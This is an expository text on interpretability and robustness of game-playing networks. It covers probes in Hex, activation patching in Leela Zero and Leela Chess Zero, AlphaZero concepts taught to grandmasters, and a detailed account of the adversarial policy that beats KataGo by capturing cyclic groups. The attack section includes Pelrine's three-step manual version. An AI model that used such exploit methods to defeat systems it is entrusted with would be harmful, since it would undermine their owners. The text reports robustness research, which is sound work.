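Probes for the long-term patterns were most accurate in the network's middle layers, and probes for the short-term patterns in its final layers. Agents with two and four layers showed the same division. Lovering and colleagues also see this division in the chess results, where decoding worked best at later layers for check than for material, though the chess study was not designed to compare the two kinds of concept.

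They offer two explanations. First, a short-term pattern involves chains that reach the edges, so the network may need more layers to combine information from across the board. Second, such a pattern bears directly on the next move, and the last layers feed the policy head.

The probe for short-term bridges may partly be detecting that Black has a won position, because in the generated boards a short-term bridge wins the game by definition. The value head has to estimate whether Black is winning, and that information is probably easiest to read just before the output. If so, the two probes may be picking up different things, and the representation of a bridge need not move from one part of the network to another as the game nears its end.

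### What a behavioural test adds to a probe

An agent whose network encodes a concept can score high on a probe and still fail to find the right moves. A high pass rate on forced positions rules this out. The result is also more general than good play in ordinary games would be, because the test positions are generated with random stones around the patterns, and many of these boards would probably never come up in self-play.

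But the two results together don't show that the agent uses the decoded information to choose its moves. Lovering and colleagues compared averages over different sets of boards, and they acknowledge that they did not check whether failing to recognise a pattern on a particular board leads the agent to fail to use it there. If a probe missed the bridge on 10 of 100 boards and the agent also played wrongly on 10, the averages would be the same whether those were the same boards or entirely different ones.

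They also point out that in all their tests of connecting patterns, the opponent is about to complete a winning chain and the agent must stop it. An agent that had learned only to block such chains might pass many of the tests. Pass rates differed somewhat between concepts, which suggests that the particular pattern matters, but the researchers describe the rates as similar.

A pass rate also doesn't measure how much a concept matters in ordinary games. Pálsson and Björnsson, in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, measured this for chess by retraining Stockfish's neural network without the positions that contain a given concept. Each restricted version then played 9,000 games against the regular one. The version trained without positions where only one side has the bishop pair scored 46.9%, and the version trained without the equivalent positions for a pair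 of knights scored 48.6%. Removing the bishop-pair positions lowered the rating by about twice as much, although probes decoded the two concepts from the regular network with almost equal accuracy.

Across six concepts, the accuracy of linear probes correlated at 0.69 with the loss of playing strength, though with so few concepts this could be due to chance. Pálsson and Björnsson got a closer match by comparing how well a concept could be decoded from the regular network and from the one trained without it, but this method requires training a new network for every concept.

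A more basic limit of the behavioural tests is that someone has to think of each concept before writing a test for it. Lovering and colleagues took their concepts from guides to Hex strategy. If the agent misjudged a pattern that the guides don't mention, it could score perfectly on all nine tests without revealing the mistake.

The main agent makes such mistakes, or at least mistakes that its test results don't explain. It can use all seven connecting and ladder concepts to win, but it loses about 8% of its games as Black against MoHex. Black can always win with perfect play, so each of those losses contains at least one error by the agent. A perfect opponent finds these errors without a list of concepts. Larger games such as Go have no perfect opponent, so researchers have to train an opponent to look for errors.

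## Stronger tests than decoding: altering Leela's activations and teaching AlphaZero's concepts to people

The Hex study left open whether the agent uses the information that probes decode from its network. Researchers can test this with an intervention, in which they change some of the activations while the network evaluates a position and see whether the output changes.

### One channel that matters for ladders in Go

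In 2023, Haoxing Du and colleagues used interventions to study how Leela Zero processes ladders. Leela Zero is an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. Its largest network has 40 residual blocks with 256 channels. The team chose it over KataGo because KataGo's input already marks stones that a ladder would capture. They studied the network without search.

A ladder in Go is a chase in which the attacker puts a group in atari again and again. It is unrelated to the ladders in Hex. In the position below, X is Black, O is White, and it is Black's turn.

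```
    A B C D E F G
 7  . . . . . . .
 6  . . . . * . .
 5  . . . . . . .
 4  . X . . . . .
 3  . X O . . . .
 2  . . X . . . .
 1  . . . . . . .
```

Black plays D3, leaving the white stone with one liberty, at C4. White extends there and has two liberties, C5 and D4. Black takes C5, White extends to D4, Black takes E4, and the chase zigzags towards the upper right. When White reaches the top edge at F7, only one liberty remains, and Black captures eight stones.

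Now suppose White already has a stone at E6, the point marked with an asterisk. When the fleeing group reaches E5, it connects to that stone and has three liberties, so Black can no longer put it in atari with one move. Go players call such a stone a ladder breaker. On a full-sized board, it can be far from where the chase starts.

Du and colleagues generated 50 minimal pairs. Both boards in a pair contain the same ladder with the attacker to move, but only one has a breaker. On average (taken over the logarithms), the policy head gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. To find out which activations carry the difference, the team used activation patching:

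1. Run the board with the breaker through the network and save its activations.
2. Run the board without the breaker, but overwrite one chosen part of the activations with the saved values.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual and read off the new probability *p* of the ladder move.

They expressed the result as a share of the original difference:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}} - \log p_{\text{no breaker}}}.$$

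An effect of 0% means overwriting the part made no difference, and 100% means the network treated the ladder move as if the breaker were on the board.

Patching only channel 118 in the first five blocks replaced 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers that the blocks output, and it had an effect of 79.9%. By the formula, that lowers the probability of the ladder move from about 40% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%.

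The channel also responds about as early as it can. Information can travel at most two points across the board per block, so in one of the team's examples, information about the breaker needed at least four blocks to reach the ladder. By then, channel 118 already differed sharply between the two boards.

The team found that channel 118 does not detect whether a ladder exists. When they moved a black stone to remove the ladder, the move probabilities changed completely, but the channel looked almost the same. Other parts of the network must therefore detect the ladder. A probe trained on the 50 pairs to predict whether the ladder works would probably have done well on this channel, since every board in the set contains a ladder, and its success would have wrongly suggested that the channel is a ladder detector.

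The rest of the computation is much more spread out. Du and colleagues found 154 combinations of block and channel that help form the signal in channel 118, but together these reproduced only about 40% of its effect.

The team say they aimed to explain the network's behaviour only on a narrow set of positions, because they considered a general explanation of such a large network out of reach. Channel 118 handles ladders that run in one of the four diagonal directions, and the other directions seem to have similar channels. The test ladders had only two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ones much less well. Du and colleagues attribute the trouble with long ladders to training, where such ladders hardly ever appear because players who can see how a ladder will end rarely play it out.

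In one case, the team used the network's weights to predict odd behaviour. The policy head's weights showed that the network stores information about passing mainly along the top edge of the board, but that activity in the third row from the bottom also raises the probability of a pass. The researchers built a position with its best moves in that row and compared it with its three other rotations. All four are equivalent under the rules of Go, but the network was two to three times as likely to pass in the first. The team found this small error by inspecting the weights, without training an opponent. They suggested studying liberty counting next, since it might explain the attack on KataGo.

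### Future moves in a chess network

A ladder breaker is already on the board when a Go network evaluates the position, but Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked inside a chess network for moves that had not yet been played. A human player who sacrifices a knight has usually seen the follow-up that justifies it. A network without search might do something similar, or it might have learned that sacrifices that fit a certain pattern tend to work.

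They studied a transformer from the volunteer project Leela Chess Zero. It has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. In every layer, 24 attention heads pass information between squares. Each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much information each square takes from every other. A slightly smaller network of this kind, playing without search, reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. That is far better than most amateurs but below the best humans, so the network by itself is not superhuman.

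#### Choosing the puzzles

Look-ahead should be easiest to find in positions that can't be solved without it. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line. To remove the easy ones, they discarded any puzzle where a much smaller network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. They also discarded puzzles where Leela gave any of these moves less than 50%, because a network that misses the solution can't be expected to represent it. Finally, they kept only puzzles where the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced. About 22,500 puzzles remained, or one in forty.

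For each puzzle, the researchers needed a second board to patch activations from. They tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece, and kept those that cut Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10% but hardly affected the small network. The altered board therefore differs in a detail that matters for the solution but that a weaker network fails to detect.

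#### What patching one square did

In one of the puzzles, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate from h4. Jenner and colleagues patched one square in one layer at a time. In the early layers, patching had the largest effect at the one square where the inputs differed. In the last layers, it had the largest effect at g6, where the policy head reads off the knight move. In the middle layers, it had the largest effect at h4, even though White doesn't move a piece there until after Black's reply.

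The same pattern held across the whole set. The researchers measured the fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). In layer 10, patching the square where the follow-up move lands reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching whichever of the other 61 squares had the largest effect in each puzzle reduced them by only 0.55 on average.

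One attention head in layer 12 appears to pass this information from the follow-up's square to the square of the immediate move. Setting the single weight between these two squares to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, removing the single weight reduced the log odds by less than 1.5, so this head is probably only one of several routes for the information.

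Other heads have weights that match the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. If the follow-up is a rook move to h4, the rook heads could help work out what a rook would attack from there. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the relevant piece from taking information from the follow-up's square, leaving only the connection to the square the piece comes from. They tested this on puzzles whose lines continue beyond the follow-up, and in 60% of them the log odds fell by at least 1.5.

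Finally, they trained a probe to predict the follow-up's landing square from the activations. The probe is given the landing square of the immediate move and scores pairs of squares by multiplying their activations together, which makes it slightly more complex than a linear probe. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. The patching results also show that the network's choice depends on what it stores at that square.

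Decoding and patching don't always agree. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that probes can also decode the square where the opponent's reply will land, but patching that square had little direct effect when it differed from the squares of the player's own moves. The probe's accuracy alone would not have shown this. The reply may influence the network's choice in a way that patching misses, or its square may not matter much.

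#### Planning or recognising a pattern

Jenner and colleagues restrict their claim to tactically complex positions. In 83% of the puzzles that passed their filters, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply captures on the square where the player has just moved, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece. In the other 17% of the filtered puzzles, the effects were noticeably weaker, and the special weight in layer 12 no longer had more effect than the head's other weights combined.

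The results also leave open what kind of computation the network performs. It might represent the rook's move to h4 and work out the consequences, or it might have learned a rule that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach the h-file. Such a rule would also need information from h4. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the findings show an algorithm or a form of reasoning. Cruz, who extended the experiments, says the experiments cannot settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

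Cruz's extensions make it less likely that Leela relies on a collection of narrow rules. The original study followed only one line of play. Cruz collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the follow-up move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if the network compares the two continuations.

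Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves in a line, though the fourth was barely decodable. The head in layer 12 responded to similar arrangements of squares whether they came early or late in the line, so its function seems fairly general. But its importance varied greatly with the type of puzzle. It mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to and the follow-up landed on a different square. It also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate.

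### Look-ahead that works while the move is wrong

Jenner and colleagues' original look-ahead study used only puzzles that Leela solves. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests on the same network with puzzles where a middle layer favors the right move but the final output doesn't. To read a move from a middle layer, they switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the activations to the policy head. They then applied the original study's filters, except that the network had to miss the first move, which left 8,648 puzzles. In these puzzles, the network still gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played.

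Nearly all the signs of look-ahead remained. Patching the follow-up move's landing square had an unusually large effect, and the same weight in layer 12 mattered. Probes decoded the follow-up move in up to 79% of these puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones. Part of that gap may come from the puzzles themselves, because probes on a random network also did worse on them.

These mistakes follow a pattern. About 87% of the missed solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network prefers a quiet move. In 97% of the puzzles, its own value head rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it chose. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, and they tested this with Stockfish's hand-written functions, the same source that McGrath and colleagues used for their probes. For a concept *c*, such as the strength of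 the opponent's threats, they computed how much the network's preferred moves change it:

$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big],$$

where π(*m*) is the probability of move *m*, *s* is the current position and *s*ₘ is the position after the move. Over the last layers, the preferred moves did increasingly more to protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

The researchers then calculated how to change the activations to alter this preference, averaging over positions from ordinary play. When they added a change after layer 13 that reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. Random changes helped much less.

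This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that the intervention only lets the network play solutions it has already found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward sacrifices, so a push towards bolder play would help with many of them even if the network had not already found the solutions. With the change, the network gained 519 puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

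The training objective doesn't seem to cause these misses. When Sandmann and colleagues tested the missed puzzles with the search that produces Leela's training targets, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. The network would have learned to play these moves if the positions had come up in training, but they most likely never did. The full engine also finds the moves with enough search, but it would need fewer visits if it took its move probabilities from the second-to-last layer.

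Premise 3, that the network plays by the concepts researchers can decode, is therefore too simple even where interventions support it. On the missed puzzles, researchers can decode the follow-up move, and the network's representation of it raises the probability of the correct move, but other influences outweigh it. Evidence that a network uses a piece of information is thus not enough to predict whether that information will decide the move.

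### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to another network

The experiments so far began with something people already understood. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero's chess network that human players don't have. They had no human labels to predict, so they judged whether a concept was real by testing whether a learner could pick it up from examples and apply it to new positions.

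They began with positions from AlphaZero's own games where two late versions of the network, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Ideas that separate two such strong versions are likely to be advanced ones. In each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line that it prefers and others that it examines and rejects. A concept that explains the choice should be more strongly present along the preferred line. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for a vector **v** that solves

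$$\min \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{+} \ge \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{z}_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T,$$

where **z**ₜ⁺ and **z**ₜ⁻ are a layer's activations after *t* moves of the preferred and the rejected line. (The inequality needs a margin to be useful, since **v** = 0 would otherwise satisfy it.) As with the sparse probes, most of the weights end up at zero. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also compared the preferred line with several rejected ones that branch off at different moves, which leaves fewer vectors that fit by accident.

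Many of the resulting vectors captured familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. For each vector, they collected other positions where it also separated the preferred line from a rejected one, as examples of its concept. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the examples, trained it to match the final version's move probabilities on some of them, and tested it on the rest. This test eliminated 97.6% of the vectors.

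A student can also improve just because its teacher is stronger, so Schut and colleagues trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved significantly less on the concept's test positions than those trained on the concept's examples. In the cases they show, 50 passes through a small set of examples brought a student to a level that AlphaZero reached after between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. But students trained on a concept's examples also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions, so some of the benefit was general, perhaps because the examples make unusually good training material.

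The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the main directions in which each set of activations varies. They then compared how well *k* directions from each set could reconstruct the concept vector:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{human}}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i \mathbf{u}_i^{\text{AZ}}\Big\rVert^2 .$$

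A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the vector better than human games do. They kept only vectors with a positive score at every *k* they tried, which eliminated a further 27.1% of those that passed the first filter. A concept that passes this test is novel only relative to a sample of human games, so a grandmaster might still know the idea but rarely get to use it.

### Four grandmasters

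Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the remaining concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each player first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never told the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

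One concept combines small improvements in piece placement with an unusual long-term sacrifice. In one of its puzzles, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first plays the bishop to g5 and retreats it to e3 only after a black pawn attacks it by advancing to h6. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king. Several moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. Without the pawn on h6, White would be lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's lines and two of four afterwards.

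All four players improved:

| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which they call statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If eight concepts went up, two went down and the net gain was 11 puzzles, the results vary enough between concepts that the standard error should be at least 0.3.

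The researchers call the study a proof of concept because of the small sample. They report no control group for the human part, such as players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before taking the same final test. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player might simply have learned to look for strange, quiet moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it is less of a concern with players who already look for such moves. They assigned the puzzles to the two tests at random, but with only four per concept in each test, one set could easily have been harder. The player who scored zero on the first test improved the most and the player with the highest first score improved the least, a pattern that luck in the first test would also produce.

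A successful lesson shows that a concept's puzzles share something a learner can use. It doesn't identify what they share, which Schut and colleagues admit isn't always clear to a human reader. It also doesn't show that the shared idea is sound, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. If AlphaZero had misjudged a whole class of positions, a grandmaster who learned to make the same mistake would have scored higher too.

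## KataGo: the attack that captures cyclic groups

In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beats KataGo by steering games into positions the program misjudges, making those mistakes visible.

The idea of training a player against one fixed program came from work on simulated robots. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents for programs that control humanoid bodies. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. Their blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker, and it trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning through what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

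The robot programs were well below human level. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues attacked a target closer to superhuman strength, a private copy of AlphaZero. They trained an opponent that beat the copy at Go in 90% of games when the copy played without search and in 65% when it used 800 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that, with 800 visits, the copy's level was between that of a top-300 human player and slightly above that of the best.

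### Training against a victim that never changes

KataGo's network stays fixed throughout the attack, so the adversary can treat KataGo's replies as part of the game's rules. Suppose the adversary plays move *a* in position *s*, and KataGo replies with *b*. The adversary then faces the position *s*ₐᵦ with probability

$$\Pr(s_{ab} \mid s, a) = \pi_v(b \mid s_a),$$

where *s*ₐ is the position after the adversary's move and π with the subscript *v* stands for the probabilities with which the victim chooses its replies. The two-player game has become a one-player problem, which is to find the moves that win most often given these replies. Nothing in it rewards good Go as such. A move that loses to any competent answer is excellent if KataGo never finds the answer.

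Ordinary tree search would steer the adversary away from such moves because it uses the searching program's own network for both sides, as if the opponent evaluated positions the same way. When KataGo is to move, Wang and colleagues' search instead samples the reply from KataGo's policy head. When the adversary is to move, the search uses the usual score, but the averages and visit counts leave out positions where KataGo is to move, unless the game has ended there.

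Suppose the adversary can set a trap that wins unless KataGo finds one reply, and KataGo's policy head gives that reply a probability of 1%. An ordinary search that discovers the reply will visit it more and more often and end up scoring the trap close to −1. The modified search samples the reply only about once in a hundred times, so the trap's average value is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98, and the adversary sets it.

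This method predicts KataGo's moves perfectly when KataGo plays without search (apart from a small averaging step), but it underestimates KataGo's strength when it searches. Wang and colleagues also tried a recursive version, which runs KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the tree. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, that could take about 2.5 million network evaluations for a single move. They used the first method, which needs less computation, for training and for most of their matches.

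The adversary's network starts with random weights and would lose almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so Wang and colleagues gave it a curriculum. It first played an early, small KataGo network without search, and moved on to a later one whenever it won more than half its games. Once it reached the eleventh network, the strongest with a reliable rating, the researchers gradually raised KataGo's search visits to 131,072, requiring a 75% win rate at most steps before moving on. The adversary could learn even from lost games because it was also trained on KataGo's extra targets, such as which player will own each point at the end of the game.

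The adversary's network has six blocks of 96 channels, against KataGo's 40 blocks of 256, and takes about a fiftieth as much compute to run. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a data-centre graphics processor, and nearly all of that went to running KataGo. The total is about 14% of the estimated 15,881 days used to train the KataGo network, though the adversary played under 2% as many games. The share of compute is higher because KataGo searched thousands of positions before every move in the last part of the curriculum.

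### The passing trick

The first weakness the researchers found was that KataGo could be led to pass too early, a flaw unrelated to cyclic groups. An earlier adversary secured one corner, let KataGo take the rest of the board, scattered a few stones in KataGo's area and passed. KataGo passed too, which ended the game. Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and given KataGo the win. Under the computer rules, the stones stayed on the board, so the empty points around them bordered both colours and counted for neither player. The adversary's corner counted in full, so the adversary won.

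After about 20 V100 GPU-days of training, this adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, although KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) reports that some Go players doubted that getting KataGo to pass was a real exploit, because it works only under computer rules. But KataGo had trained on these rules, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for human-style play, so passing was a mistake in the game it was playing. The mistake was shallow, though, and KataGo stopped making it at about 32 visits of search. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of the article suspects that Timbers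 and colleagues had found much the same error in AlphaZero, since an early version of their paper described a glitch in how AlphaZero evaluates passes late in the game.

Wang and colleagues blocked the passing trick by adding a rule to KataGo's code that lets it pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside territory the opponent can't take away. The passing adversary lost all 1,600 games against this defended version. The rule weakened KataGo only slightly, since the defended version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original when both used 2,048 visits. The researchers then repeated the attack on the defended version, which produced the adversary that captures cyclic groups.

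The adversary's early attacks were cruder. After about 220 million training steps, it led KataGo to form large groups with few liberties, surrounded by kos and single stones in atari. These attacks beat the network alone but almost never beat KataGo searching with 4,096 visits. From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked cyclic groups. It started to win consistently against KataGo with search only towards 500 million steps, when it had learned to set longer traps.

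### Win rates, and a novice who beats the winner

The finished adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | no | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

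The passing rule introduces a weakness of its own. In some positions the best move is to pass, but the rule forces the defended KataGo to play a move that loses stones, and another of the team's adversaries learned to exploit this. The adversary that captures loops does just as well against the original KataGo, which plays without the rule, so it must be exploiting something else.

With only 50 games, the adversary's true win rate at 10 million visits could be from about 58% to 84%. Even the low end would be remarkable, because KataGo was searching 76 times as many positions as any opponent the adversary had met in training. That much search takes KataGo more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

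Few of the games are close. *Cyclic attack*, a page of game records on the team's website, lists eight of the games played at 10 million visits. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives up most of the board to set the trap, so the result depends on whether the capture succeeds.

Wang and colleagues wrote simple programs that played random moves, filled the edge of the board, traced a spiral or mirrored KataGo's moves. Only the mirroring program ever beat the defended KataGo, and very rarely, even when KataGo played without search. Positions unlike those in KataGo's training are therefore not enough to make it lose, so the adversary must have found particular positions that do.

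The team's Go novice, Tony Wang, beat this adversary in both of their recorded games, by 36.5 and 65.5 points according to *Human games*, another page on the website. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games on a public server, where it reached its rank of about 17 kyu. These tests were imperfect because the adversary's search modeled its human opponents as KataGo without search, so it predicted the wrong replies. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have changed much, because the attack transfers poorly even between different KataGo networks.

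The circle of results, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats strong humans and a novice beats the adversary, also shows what ratings leave out. In the Elo system, a win rate *p* corresponds to a rating difference of

$$400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A win rate of 95.7% would place the adversary about 540 Elo points above KataGo at 4,096 visits, and therefore far above every human player, but its results against people are those of a beginner. No single rating fits both results, and KataGo's rating from ordinary matches can't predict how it will do against such an opponent. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that games like Go become more transitive (stronger players beat weaker ones more reliably) as skill increases. On that view, a program as strong as KataGo should rarely lose to a player this weak.

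Greater strength may have made KataGo easier to trap. Partway through the adversary's training, its win rate against an early, weak KataGo network fell while its win rate against later networks rose. The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, examined a sample of the games. The early network was probably no better at detecting the danger, but when it was far ahead it made many unnecessary defensive moves, and some of these happened to save the threatened group. Beginners often play this way too, while stronger players move where they can earn more points.

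### One game, from bait to capture

Pelrine, a 6-dan amateur, also analyzed a typical win. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits, and a slightly earlier version of the adversary played White. In the small ring shown at the start, White's stone inside the loop served as bait, and White's stones outside cut the loop off from the rest of the board. The real game has the same parts, but White needed more than 150 moves to assemble them.

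White began with poor moves. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human in its position would also have had a large advantage. At move 20, White started to build the bait, a square group of four stones in one quarter of the board that players would normally consider dead. Elsewhere, White stayed close to the edges and left the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this helps the attack later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it ignores many of White's moves there.

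At move 74, White began using its seemingly dead stones again. Over the next hundred moves or so, it surrounded the black stones around them in the top left. The black stones had linked into a loop, with the seemingly dead stones inside and White's new stones outside. The encirclement was slow and full of gaps, and Black had many chances to break out or make the group safe.

KataGo, playing Black, had its last chance to save the group at move 189. A straightforward move would have saved it, and Black would still have won by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found that move, but KataGo played elsewhere. The game lasted another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

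For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate collapses only shortly before the capture, often one move before. The adversary's own estimate changes much more gradually.

KataGo's estimate sometimes swings back and forth before the capture. *Game analysis*, on the team's website, follows a game against KataGo with 4,096 visits in which the adversary captured the loop at move 273. KataGo's estimated winning chance was 91% at move 248, less than 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272. The two sides were fighting over a ko at the time, and on several turns KataGo's search evidently found the danger and then missed it again. The estimate would not have jumped like this if KataGo had consistently misjudged the loop as safe.

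Pelrine also examined ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, it had created a loop or come within one stone of doing so. In four, it could have captured the loop at once or on its next turn with correct play, but it let KataGo save the stones, in some cases because it had not predicted that KataGo would defend. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement or connected the loop to another group. KataGo may have detected the danger in these six games, but its moves would also have been natural for a player far ahead and tidying up.

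### What more search repairs

The adversary's win rate falls as KataGo searches more, but this alone doesn't show that KataGo judges loops better. The adversary simulates an opponent without search, so its predictions get worse as the real KataGo looks further ahead. KataGo might also form fewer loops when it searches more.

Pelrine chose ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and went back to its last chance to win each one. The researchers then gave KataGo more visits and checked whether it ranked a winning move first. It did so in two positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, seven with 250,000 and eight with 500,000. More search therefore corrects many of these mistakes, although in one position KataGo found the right move at 50,000 visits and dropped it again at 100,000.

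The adversary can respond by setting deeper traps. In 25 games that it won against KataGo with 10 million visits, an average of 8.4 moves passed between KataGo's last chance and the capture. The average was 6.4 in 25 games that an earlier version of the adversary won against KataGo with 1,600 visits. If each side has three plausible options per turn, two extra moves multiply the number of sequences to search by nine.

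For the hardest test, the researchers picked five random games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and again went back to the last position in each that it could still have won. They gave it 1 billion visits for that one move, about a hundred times as many as programs use in typical computer tournaments. It still chose a losing move in all five positions.

The search almost certainly tried the winning moves in these five failures, so a low probability from the policy head can't fully explain them. By the search formula given earlier, with α set to 1, an untried move with a policy probability of only 0.001 would have a bonus of about 32 after a billion visits, which no difference in value could outweigh. Presumably the losing moves kept looking just as good because the network kept rating the doomed group as safe in most of the positions further down the tree.

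The five positions come from games that KataGo had already lost, so they don't show how often it would lose a whole game with a billion visits per move. With that much search, it might avoid some of the traps earlier in the game. Unlimited search would in principle remove every mistake, but no computer available to the researchers could come close to that.

In another respect, the win rates understate the weakness. The adversary lost nine of its 50 games against KataGo with 1 million visits, but in five of those it had a winning position and let the loop escape, so KataGo reached a lost position in 46 games. The researchers replayed the five mistakes using the recursive search, which simulates some of KataGo's look-ahead, and the adversary found the correct move every time. In two of the positions, simulating just 10 of KataGo's visits was enough.

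### Other programs, and a human attacker

To test whether an attack tuned so closely to one network would work against others, Wang and colleagues ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero (up to 40,000 visits) and ELF OpenGo (80,000 visits). The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, even though it was no longer playing KataGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

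These rates are low, but a player of novice strength should win no games. One of the attack's authors calculated, in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top human would rank among the best 250 in the world. In the same discussion, Wu, KataGo's creator, reported that he had set up test positions by hand for Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and that all three badly misjudged cyclic groups. He thinks the win rates are low mainly because the adversary had trained only against KataGo.

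Stronger evidence came from Pelrine, who studied the adversary's games and then used the attack without any help from a computer. Pelrine's version has three steps:

1. Build a small group inside the opponent's area and let the program surround it, so that its stones close into a loop.
2. Surround the loop, loosely at first.
3. Remove its escape routes and liberties before the program reacts, while keeping enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

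With this plan, Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, where top professionals normally have no chance. Pelrine also won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. On a public server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program there, which ran a modified KataGo. In the remaining game, the capture worked, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

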